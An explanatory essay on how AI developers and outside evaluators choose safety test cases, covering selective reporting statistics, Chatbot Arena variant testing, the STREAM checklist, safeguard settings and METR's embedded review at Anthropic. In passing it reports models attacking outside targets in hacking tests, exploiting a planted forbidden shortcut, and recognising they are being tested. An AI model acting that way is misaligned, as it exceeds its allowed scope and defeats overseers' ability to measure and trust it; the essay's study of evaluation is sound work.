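# Who should choose the test cases when AI developers evaluate their own models

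## What an evaluation is made of and who decides each part

A safety evaluation tests how an AI model behaves when a user asks it for help with something harmful, or when the model gets a chance to do damage on its own. A tester gives the model inputs, judges each response by some rule, and draws a conclusion about how the model will behave in general. An input and its judging rule make up a test case, and a set of cases that testers run and score together is a suite. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run many suites before they release a model and publish the results in a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. The conclusion depends on the choice of cases as well as on the model, and the company that built the model often chooses the cases.

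Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a typical result. When testers sent the model harmful requests, 94.67% of its responses were harmless, meaning they did not further the harm. The figure was 99.53% on claude.ai, the company's consumer website, because a system prompt there (standing instructions that precede every conversation) tells the model to take more care. "The model rarely helps with harmful requests" is a fair summary of both results, but "rarely" means one request in 19 in the first case and one in 213 in the second, an elevenfold difference.

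### The decisions behind one number

Someone has to decide which harms to look for before anyone writes a test case. Anthropic started from its Usage Policy, the company's rules on what customers may do with its models, and covered 16 policy areas. A harm outside those areas has no test cases, so the evaluation records no failures for it. The developer usually chooses which harms to cover, though outside bodies sometimes add to them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, wrote a new evaluation for that model after other models had attacked real open-source software projects.

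The population is the full set of situations that the test cases represent. For the 94.67% figure, it is single messages in seven languages that are harmful or clearly break the policy. This excludes harmful conversations that build up slowly, where results can be very different. On suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 99.30% of single risky messages when tested without a system prompt, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of long simulated conversations. The two numbers are not strictly comparable because the grading rule also differs. Whoever designs the suite chooses the population, sometimes without writing it down. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry, recommends stating whether a test represents typical users, specialists or people with bad intentions.

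The designer still has to fill the suite with test cases. For its long test conversations, Anthropic has its own policy experts write a persona, goals and tactics for an imaginary user, and an older Claude model writes that user's messages. OpenAI builds one of its main suites from real conversations that its existing models handled less than ideally.

Whoever runs the test also chooses the elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, training or time used to draw out a behaviour. Small changes in wording can change a score a lot, according to the *Issue Brief*, a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. For example, UK AISI tested the model Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when the rules more explicitly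 put the internet off limits.

The grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, decides whether a response counts as a failure. In one of Anthropic's cases, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose but then explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's grader flagged many such responses for their procedural detail, even where the model discouraged drug use. The company grades strictly to see more kinds of failure. A more lenient rule would have raised the 94.67% score without any change in the model.

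Anthropic compares the 94.67% score with those of its earlier models, which were between 96% and 97%, but names no pass mark there. Developers do set thresholds for the gravest risks, but often in words rather than numbers. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Anthropic gathers data on a newer model and then simply decides whether it has crossed a threshold. He wanted to know what higher number in the biology tests would have triggered it. He agreed with that particular decision, though, and thinks most such decisions turn out well.

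The model version also matters, because a company saves many snapshots during training and can run each with or without safeguards. Anthropic reports that for this suite it used the final snapshot, switched off the extra protections it applies in production, and tested claude.ai with a "near-final" system prompt. Manheim points out in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that evaluators sometimes fail to report which version they tested.

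The developer's release schedule often determines when outside testers have to stop. Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. It concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were weak evidence either way, because the testing period was short and the model often remarked that it was being tested. Attack tests also limit how many tries the attacker gets in each case. In one OpenAI suite, the model passes only if it withstands every attempt, so allowing more attempts can lower its score but never raise it.

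Last, the developer decides what to publish and how to word it. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, describes the harmless response rate as "slightly lower" than a predecessor's without giving a figure. There can be good reasons to leave details out. ISED advises evaluators to withhold attack methods and weapons-related questions, and to describe how they built such a dataset instead.

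Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 in-house, and it appears to have made all of these decisions itself for the 94.67% figure. Several of them, such as the strict grading and the missing safeguards, made the model look worse.

### Three routes to selective reporting

Selective reporting means choosing cases, runs, model versions or results so that what the public sees looks better or worse than the full set, which can be done without falsifying anything.

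Suppose users send a model two kinds of harmful requests. Blunt requests make up 80%, and the model helps with 1% of them. The other 20% use a story or research as a pretext, and the model helps with 21% of those. The failure rate, the share of cases in this population where the model does the unwanted thing, is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%.

A developer can lower the failure rate it publishes through its choice of test cases. If it fills the suite with blunt requests, the rate will be about 1%.

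A developer can also choose which runs to report. Suppose it draws 100 cases at random from the whole population, and the model fails five of them on average. Luck alone will produce two or fewer failures in about 12% of such runs. If the developer draws a fresh hundred ten times and reports only the lowest result, it has a 72% chance of being able to publish a failure rate of 2% or less. The same problem arises with model versions. If a company tests ten equally safe snapshots and reports the best score, that score is the best only by luck. If the company then ships a different snapshot, the reported score describes a model that nobody uses.

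A developer can lower the reported failure rate by choosing which results to publish, without tampering with the cases or runs. Suppose it runs four suites of equal size, once each, on the final model and finds failure rates of 1%, 2%, 1% and 16%. The average is again 5%, but if the report leaves out the fourth suite, the reader sees an average of 1.3%.

Every published number in these examples is true, and an auditor who checked it against the logs of the published run would find nothing wrong. To notice the problem, the auditor would need the pool from which the cases came, a log of every run and version, or a list of every suite the developer completed. A team can bias its number without intending to deceive anyone, for example by rerunning a suite because the first result looked like a bug and stopping once the result looks sensible. Critics can also bias a number, by testing only the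 disguised requests and announcing that the model helps with 21% of harmful requests.

### Whether a failure can happen, and how often it does

That 21% would be fine if the critic explained what it measured. A stress test checks whether a failure can happen at all. One instance is enough to show that it can, so it makes sense to choose hard or dangerous cases, where failures are most likely. Random cases work badly for this. If a model does something terrible once in 100,000 requests, a random sample of 500 has about a 0.5% chance of including even one instance.

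Sometimes a tester wants to know how often a failure happens in real use. The test set then has to contain the same kinds of cases in the same proportions, including the routine ones. A set of hard cases will usually overstate the rate, and nobody can correct it without knowing how common such cases are in use.

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, show how widely results can differ between evaluations. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym and planted a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding test infrastructure. At maximum reasoning effort, and without production safeguards, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, and an automated monitor flagged Sol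 for serious misbehaviour in 0.135% of them. The tests look for different kinds of misbehaviour, so the two rates are not directly comparable. It would also be a serious mistake to treat 55.4% as a rate for everyday work, or to take 0.135% as reassurance about what Sol does when a task is impossible. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing under both ordinary and hostile conditions because each kind of test misses risks that the other can find.

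Astra never attacked the shortcut. In its launch post, OpenAI reported this as going beyond the intended scope in "0% of cases", compared with 48% for Sol, but didn't give the reasoning effort behind either figure. In the system card, but not the launch post, OpenAI cautioned that the test covers two planted services during unusually difficult problems, so a zero there is limited evidence about other tasks.

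### How much a zero is worth

Part of the answer is arithmetic. Suppose that the true failure rate is *p* and that the tester draws *n* independent cases at random from the population. The model passes any one case with probability 1 − *p*, and passes all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

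(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is nearly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

With no failures in 500 cases, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/500, or 0.6%. With no failures in 100,000 cases, it is 0.003%. If users send a million such requests a day, these bounds allow up to about 6,000 and 30 failures a day, respectively. When a suite does find failures, an ordinary confidence interval gives the range of plausible rates. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for which the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%.

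In OpenAI's replay of 54,218 tasks, the monitor flagged neither Sol nor Astra at the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for misbehaviour that is part of a broader plan. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate of such misbehaviour is about one in 18,000 tasks. But that bound holds only if the monitor catches every instance. If it catches half, the bound doubles. The bound also applies only to tasks like those of OpenAI's own staff, and it holds only if the models behave in the replay as they would in real work. They may not if they recognise that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

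Test cases can also easily lack independence. Anthropic's new suite on influence operations has sixteen scenarios with ten conversations each. A model that passed all 160 conversations would seem to have a failure rate below 1.9%. But if the ten conversations in a scenario always succeed or fail together, the tester effectively has only sixteen cases, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 17% on the failure rate.

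### Five ways of choosing the cases

The rule of three applies only after someone has chosen the cases. In the simplest arrangement, the developer's own staff choose them, using what they know about the model and its past failures. Outside experts at a government institute, a university or a testing firm can write or select the cases instead. An adversarial red team, made up of people or programs, searches for inputs that make the model fail and uses the result of each attempt to adjust the next. Evaluators can also commit to their choices before the results are in. They can seal a set of cases to prevent contamination, in which the developer sees the cases or trains on them, or they can pre-register the evaluation by recording the cases, scoring and analysis in a dated document. Random sampling draws cases from deployment traffic, the real conversations and tasks that users bring to a released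 model.

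## Cases chosen by the developer

OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers three areas of severe risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. OpenAI judges the model's abilities against danger levels it calls High and Critical. For each area, the system card lists the test suites OpenAI used for that judgement and puts others under a separate heading, "additional informational assessments".

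This split decides which results can change the rating. It is reasonable, since some suites are too new to base a decision on. But it also lets a developer keep a bad result from affecting the rating, so it protects readers only if the developer sorts its suites before it sees the scores.

### How a danger becomes a suite

Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several new biology suites. One of them, EUREKA-Bench, started from a worry that a creative model could open up dangerous new lines of research. OpenAI can't write test cases for weapons research that nobody has thought of, so as a proxy it has the model invent new methods for prediction problems in biology, such as how stable a protein is or which viruses infect which bacteria. OpenAI measures how well each method predicts results the model has not seen, and grades the method's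 novelty separately.

In another suite, Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis and estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. The 21 experiments came from seven academics who had not yet published the results, which makes it less likely that the results were in the model's training data.

A biologist could dispute several of these choices. Inventing a good method for protein stability may be weak evidence about weapons, and seven academics can't represent all of biology. The suite is also small. If each experiment were scored right or wrong and the model got about half right, the 95% interval would run from roughly 29% to 71%. OpenAI calls both suites exploratory.

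The company based other suites, such as "Challenging Prompts" (built from real conversations) and the forbidden-shortcut test, on problems it had already seen. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested for false statements using cases that users had flagged, and tested honesty by giving the model a broken search tool.

### What the developer can do that outsiders can't

A developer knows where its models have failed, including in training runs that nobody outside has seen. It also has full access to them. Anthropic, for example, offers one underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic can test the model with or without those safeguards at any time.

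Outside groups often can't test a model properly with their own cases. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) describes the problems independent groups had when testing Claude Fable 5. Separate programs called classifiers screened every prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or AI engineering. When a classifier flagged a prompt, the system either refused it or, in Anthropic's own apps, passed it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the testers were partly measuring a different model. Some testers also held back their private prompts because Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days.

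A developer can test during training, when problems are still easy to fix. Outside testers usually get access late. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, first got access to GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before release, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

Developers who choose their own test cases can also keep dangerous material in-house. A good test of bioweapons knowledge contains some of that knowledge, so it is safer if fewer organisations hold a copy.

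Developers also publish bad news. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It said it had become less certain after recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

These are strong arguments for letting developers choose many of the cases. But a company that can run every test suite on every snapshot ends up with many results, and it has a commercial reason to prefer the good ones.

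### The best of *k* candidates

Suppose a developer tests *k* equally safe candidate models once each. Each score equals the model's true safety plus a random error. If the developer publishes only the best score, it selects the score with the most favorable error, which tends to overstate the model's safety.

When the errors follow a normal curve, the expected size of the luckiest one, in standard errors, is

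E(*k*) = ∫ *x* · *k* · φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*)^(*k*−1) d*x*

φ(*x*) is the height of the normal curve at *x*, and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single error falls below *x*. Φ(*x*)^(*k*−1) is therefore the chance that all the other errors are smaller than *x*. We multiply by *k* because any of the *k* candidates could have the largest error. Evaluating the formula numerically gives 1.54 for *k* = 10 and 2.0 for *k* = 27.

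For example, if a safety suite has 500 independent cases and the true failure rate is 5%, the standard error of the measured failure rate is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 500), or about 0.97 percentage points.

| Equally safe candidates tested | Luck in the best score, in standard errors | Failure rate published, on average (truth: 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.5% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.5% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.1% |
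| 50 | 2.25 | 2.8% |

Going from one candidate to ten lowers the published rate by 1.5 points, and going from ten to fifty lowers it by only another 0.7.

The gain also depends on the size of the suite. The developer would need about 7,600 cases to keep the measured score of the best of 27 candidates within half a point of its true score. On a suite of 21 cases, the best of ten candidates with a true score of 50% would score about 17 points above that.

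The table's figures apply when each candidate gets its own random draw of cases. If all the candidates are tested on the same 500 cases, an easy or hard draw moves all their scores together. The scores then differ less, so there is less to gain from picking the best.

### At least one pass in *m* suites

A developer can also test one model on many suites and publish the suite it passes. Suppose the model is unsafe and should fail every suite, but each suite has a probability *p* of passing it by luck. If the suites are independent, the model fails all *m* of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*, so the chance of at least one pass is

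1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*

With *p* = 5%, the chance of at least one lucky pass is 40% for ten suites, 64% for twenty and 92% for fifty. Readers who saw all twenty results would expect about one lucky pass, but they might be impressed if they saw only that pass. Real suites overlap, so their results tend to rise and fall together, and the true chance is lower than the formula gives.

By the same arithmetic, an honest developer whose safe model has a 5% chance of failing each suite by bad luck will see it fail at least one of twenty suites 64% of the time. Staff then have good reason to suspect a fluke and rerun that suite. But if they rerun only the failures and keep the second result, an unsafe model's chance of passing a given suite rises from 5% to almost 10%. Rerunning the passes as well would remove the bias.

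Running more test cases reduces the effect of chance on the results, but it doesn't remove real differences between suites. A developer could run a million cases from each suite and still not report the worst result.

### Chatbot Arena and the 27 variants

The best measurements of this kind of selection come from Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models by how much people like their answers. A user types any prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength θ and sets the probability that model *i* beats model *j* at θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ). On the site's scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, and a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of the time.

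*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and published only the score they preferred. To count the private versions, the researchers collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models which company had trained them. They attributed 27 private models to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and 10 to Google. They attributed another 16 to Meta in a separate ranking for models that process images.

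Asking models who made them is an imperfect method, because models sometimes answer incorrectly. Many of the authors worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised. They disclosed this and said their own experience of submitting models had prompted the study.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two different estimates of how much private testing helped. A summary box puts the simulated gain at about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text and an appendix put it at about 50 points from 20. LMArena's organisers had criticised the 100-point figure in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, arguing that the original simulation drew scores from a bell curve with an arbitrarily chosen width, and that this width alone produced the result. They estimated that a company testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each would gain about 11 points.

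The two sides disagree much less about luck than it appears from those numbers. Singh and colleagues calculate a standard error of 6.34 points after 3,000 votes. For 50 identical variants, they estimate a gain of 17.7 points, using an approximation, √(2 ln *k*), that somewhat overestimates the gain. The exact integral gives 14 points, not far from the organisers' 11. If Meta's 27 variants had all been equally good, the gain from luck alone would be about 13 points.

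The larger figures come from real differences between variants. In an example from Singh and colleagues, the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. Luck, with a standard deviation of 6.34 points, raises the total standard deviation to √(20² + 6.34²), or about 21 points. The best of 27 variants would then score about 42 points above the average. Luck contributes about 4 of those points, or 9% (6.34²/21²). The other 38 are real, in the sense that Arena's users would go on preferring that variant.

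Arena's organisers see nothing wrong with those 38 points. Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, says that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". They are right if the company releases the variant it tested and the reader only wants to know how much Arena's users like it. Their defence is weaker when someone uses the ranking to compare companies. In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because its maker picked the best of several variants while the rival submitted only one. Singh and colleagues also point out that the version on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one customers could buy.

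In a small live experiment, Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the organisers they were the same. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlapped. The intervals extended about 20 points on either side, and with that much uncertainty two identical copies should differ by about 12 points on average. A gap of 17 is therefore unremarkable, but chance alone still put the copies several places apart in the ranking.

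The researchers then submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, that had both looked good in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models in between. The gap is about twice its standard error, so some of it probably reflects a real difference between the versions.

### How Arena changed its rules

Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every variant's score, with no option to withdraw it, and to limit how many variants each company could test, for example to three at a time. If a company could test only three in total, the expected gain from luck would fall from 2.0 standard errors to 0.85.

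The organisers rejected the charge of favouritism. They said their rules had been public since March 2024 and let any provider test as many variants as the site had room for, and that large companies test more models because they build more. But they promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, they would mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release.

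The site, now called Arena, still lets companies test several variants privately, according to its rules as of April 30, 2026, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. Arena shares those results only with the company, which can withdraw an unreleased model at any time. Once testing of a public model begins, the company can't stop it, and Arena publishes the score. If a company tested a model anonymously before releasing it, the score stays "preliminary" until "enough fresh votes" have arrived. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired, as Singh and colleagues had asked.

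New votes are a good way to reduce the effect of luck on a model's score. If luck added 13 points over the first 3,000 votes, and the model then collects another 3,000 and the site counts all the votes equally, only about 6.5 of those points remain. But new votes do not remove the advantage of choosing among variants that really differ, and a reader still can't see how many variants the company tried.

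A developer usually doesn't keep adding new cases to its safety suite to check whether the score holds up. It runs the suite, reports the score in the system card and moves on to the next model.

Arena also shows that taking the choice of cases away from the developer is not enough. Members of the public wrote the prompts and judged the answers, but Meta could still choose which of its 27 models to put forward. A developer could do the same with a safety suite written entirely by outsiders if it could run the suite privately on every snapshot and publish only one score. Each private test on Arena also gave Meta a sample of users' prompts, which it could then use in training.

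The Arena findings concern a popularity ranking, and companies may behave differently when they test for bioweapons risk. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) cite these findings and say only that similar problems might arise in safety testing in future. They also mention other ways to make a model look better, such as comparing it with a competitor's outdated score.

### What safety reports leave out

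McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM, a checklist meant to make such problems easier to spot, in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, non-profits and AI companies. It lists 28 items that a developer should report when it uses a fixed set of questions to test a model's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons. The items include the number of questions, how the graders worked, the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, the number of runs and the scores of human experts. STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, so a bad test can do well if the developer describes it fully.

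Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report separately, and then all three settled any disagreements. They also gave the companies a chance to object. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available, so reporting in the rest of the industry was probably worse.

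No report came close to a full score. OpenAI's best-documented test met 11 of 20 applicable items at least partly, Anthropic's met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. Some of these gaps would be easy to fix, since at least one company already reported 16 of the 23 items at least in part. On a virology test, for example, only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, but it left out the human scores that the other two included.

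Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. In one of the six, the experts had answered a harder version of the questions, so that comparison favors the model.

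The o3 report shows how much a question's format can affect the results. OpenAI used the Virology Capabilities Test, in which the model troubleshoots laboratory problems, and asked for the single correct answer to each question. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which seemed to show no progress. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to pick out every correct statement, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI need not have chosen the easier format in bad faith. Still, anyone who relied on the report would have missed a real gain in a dangerous skill.

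All three reports lacked seven of the items. None gave an example question, so readers have to guess what a private test contains. Anthropic described one set of 33 questions as covering "biological weapons" and the steps of making them, but that description could fit questions about recalling facts or about planning a project. Reed and colleagues think companies could publish one question with the dangerous details removed, with little risk that models would learn the test from it.

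None of the reports fully described how testers tried to draw out the model's abilities either, so outsiders couldn't judge whether a low score reflected a weak model or a weak attempt. The researchers suggest that the company show sensitive details to an independent body and print that body's statement in the report.

With so many tests, the most serious gap is that no company said concretely what results would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but with a dozen tests, a reader also needs to know how the results combine. If one alarming result out of twelve is enough to raise the risk rating, the developer should expect false alarms. If all twelve must be alarming, one reassuring result that occurred by chance can keep the rating low. Without a rule, the company can decide after it has seen the scores, which is what Mowshowitz complained about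 in Anthropic's case. Reed and colleagues would accept a public list, written in advance, of the kinds of results that would signal higher risk. They don't ask for a binding rule, since the science is young and companies may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole.

STREAM's summary checklist doesn't require a developer to list test suites that it ran but left out of its report, so a company could meet every item for three published suites without disclosing a fourth. STREAM does require the number of runs, which helps against a developer that repeats a test until it likes the answer. It also requires the exact "version(s) tested", which would expose a company that tested 27 versions and reported only the best, if the company took that to include the ones it rejected.

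The audit is also more than a year old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was already improving. Outside testers have since begun to check their own work against a standard. SecureBio, for example, checked its December 2026 report against AEF-1, a standard for independent assessments.

### Results before and after safeguards

A company usually trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and adds classifiers that block dangerous prompts or answers regardless of what the model does. A test can include both safeguards, one or neither, and the results can differ greatly depending on the choice.

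SecureBio ran one of its benchmarks on several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that had the same underlying model but different safeguards. In this benchmark, SecureBio asks a model to get around the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders for dangerous sequences.

| Variant of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| No biological safeguards | 0% |
| Biological classifiers off, first version | 2.1% |
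| Biological classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| Full production safeguards | 100% |

If OpenAI had published only the result with production safeguards, the model would have looked perfectly safe on this task, and readers would not have known that the first version depended almost entirely on its classifiers. That matters because attackers sometimes get past classifiers, and companies switch them off for trusted customers. McCaslin and colleagues warn about reporting only results with safeguards, since a model that looks harmless behind them may be dangerous once someone gets around them.

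Conversely, results without safeguards can overstate what an ordinary user could get from a model. With its biological protections removed, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8% on the same benchmark, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. The 69.8% score is a fair estimate of what someone could get out of the model after defeating every protection, but the model would have refused an ordinary user.

Safeguards can also make a model look less knowledgeable than it is. On the Virology Capabilities Test, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, against 21.6% for human experts. SecureBio excluded refused questions from that score. If safeguards had blocked half of the questions and SecureBio had marked those as wrong, the score would have fallen to about 30%, only a little above the experts' score.

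Comparisons between models need the same care. OpenAI's launch post compared Sol's 48% with Astra's 0% but mentioned the missing production safeguards only for Sol, so it is unclear whether both models ran under the same conditions.

The 2.1% in SecureBio's table also shows why a report should include results for versions that the developer has since replaced. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on October 30, and on November 6 it received updated versions in which OpenAI had fixed the problem on that benchmark. Testing before release is meant to lead to such fixes. But if the public had seen results for only the final version, it would not have known that the model's own refusals had almost completely failed on this task less than three weeks before launch.

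## Cases chosen by outside experts and government institutes

SecureBio wrote the benchmark that exposed the failed refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra. It could run the benchmark before launch only because OpenAI gave it early versions of the model, including some with safeguards switched off. Most outside evaluation works this way. An outside evaluator (a person or organization the developer doesn't employ) may be free to write any test case but still depend on the developer for the model, time to test it and permission to publish.

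### What the developer still decides

Developers usually pick their own evaluators, so a developer that wanted a mild report could hire the evaluator whose past reports were the mildest. This is the best-of-*k* problem with evaluators in place of models. It is harder to detect because the evaluators the developer passed over never produce a score.

The two sides then agree on a question, which the company often frames. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In May 2026 it published a review of one section of the February report (METR 2026). In that section, Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, based partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noticed that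 Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6, which suggested that the model couldn't do the work. A reviewer without its own test cases would have had much less evidence.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, argues that outsiders should spend less effort checking companies' claims. In her view, the claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and no company's claims cover all the important questions. She wants investigators to form their own hypotheses about the risks and look for evidence however they can. Evaluators would then choose the questions as well as the cases.

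Evaluators also need access to the model, and the kind of access they have limits which cases they can write. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. White-box access covers the whole model and lets evaluators train it further. Only evaluators who can train the model can test how easily someone who stole it could train away its refusals.

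Outside evaluators also benefit from knowing which tests the developer has already run, so they can look for what those tests missed. If they don't know which safeguards are active, they may conclude that a model lacks knowledge when a safeguard has blocked its answer.

Deadlines also affect which cases evaluators use. Writing a new test, fixing its bugs and running it again takes time, so an evaluator with a few days will mostly reuse existing tests. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio had 22 days with GPT-6.2 Astra, or about 16 working days, which is still less than the longest category Charnock and colleagues describe, more than 20 working days.

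Developers have some good reasons for these limits. An evaluator with deep access could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards, and one that works for several companies could unintentionally pass ideas between them. Attackers also target evaluators. According to METR, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with methods that other industries use, such as temporary accounts, logs of who opened which file, and rooms where auditors read documents on site.

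### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outsiders, called embedded evaluators, work inside them with roughly the access of an employee. On October 15 Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six got desks, company equipment and the use of internal tools.

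Evaluators embedded in a company could solve problems that no outside test suite can. An evaluator with a fixed set of questions sees one version of a model for a few weeks, while an embedded evaluator can follow the model through training and ask the staff what else they tried. With access to the logs, an embedded evaluator could find out whether the company tested 27 snapshots and published only the best score, or ran four suites and published three.

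On November 5, METR published the first large result, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much faster Anthropic now improves its models. The work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

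METR estimated about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 on well-specified tasks, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement gave 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

METR published the full range, from 1.1 to 2.9, rather than only the reassuring low end or the alarming high end. It had more access than almost any earlier outside evaluator, but its main measurement still relied on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

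### What Anthropic removed

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions under the October terms. Anthropic can require METR to remove some confidential information, but METR may then disclose that Anthropic used this right and say whether any finding depended heavily on the removed information.

In November, METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

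The table helps by showing readers where the gaps are, but they still can't judge METR's interpretation of the missing evidence. This matters because METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

Earlier reviews had weaker terms but fewer cuts. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently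 ruling out misalignment". METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers its pilot study at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies held back nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted otherwise.

So the assessment with the best formal protection lost the most evidence to confidentiality. This is probably because METR had seen far more confidential material by November, not because Anthropic had become more secretive. Much of that material concerned how the company improves its models, which would be useful to competitors. If so, the trade-off will get worse as evaluators get deeper access, because they will know more but be able to publish a smaller share of it.

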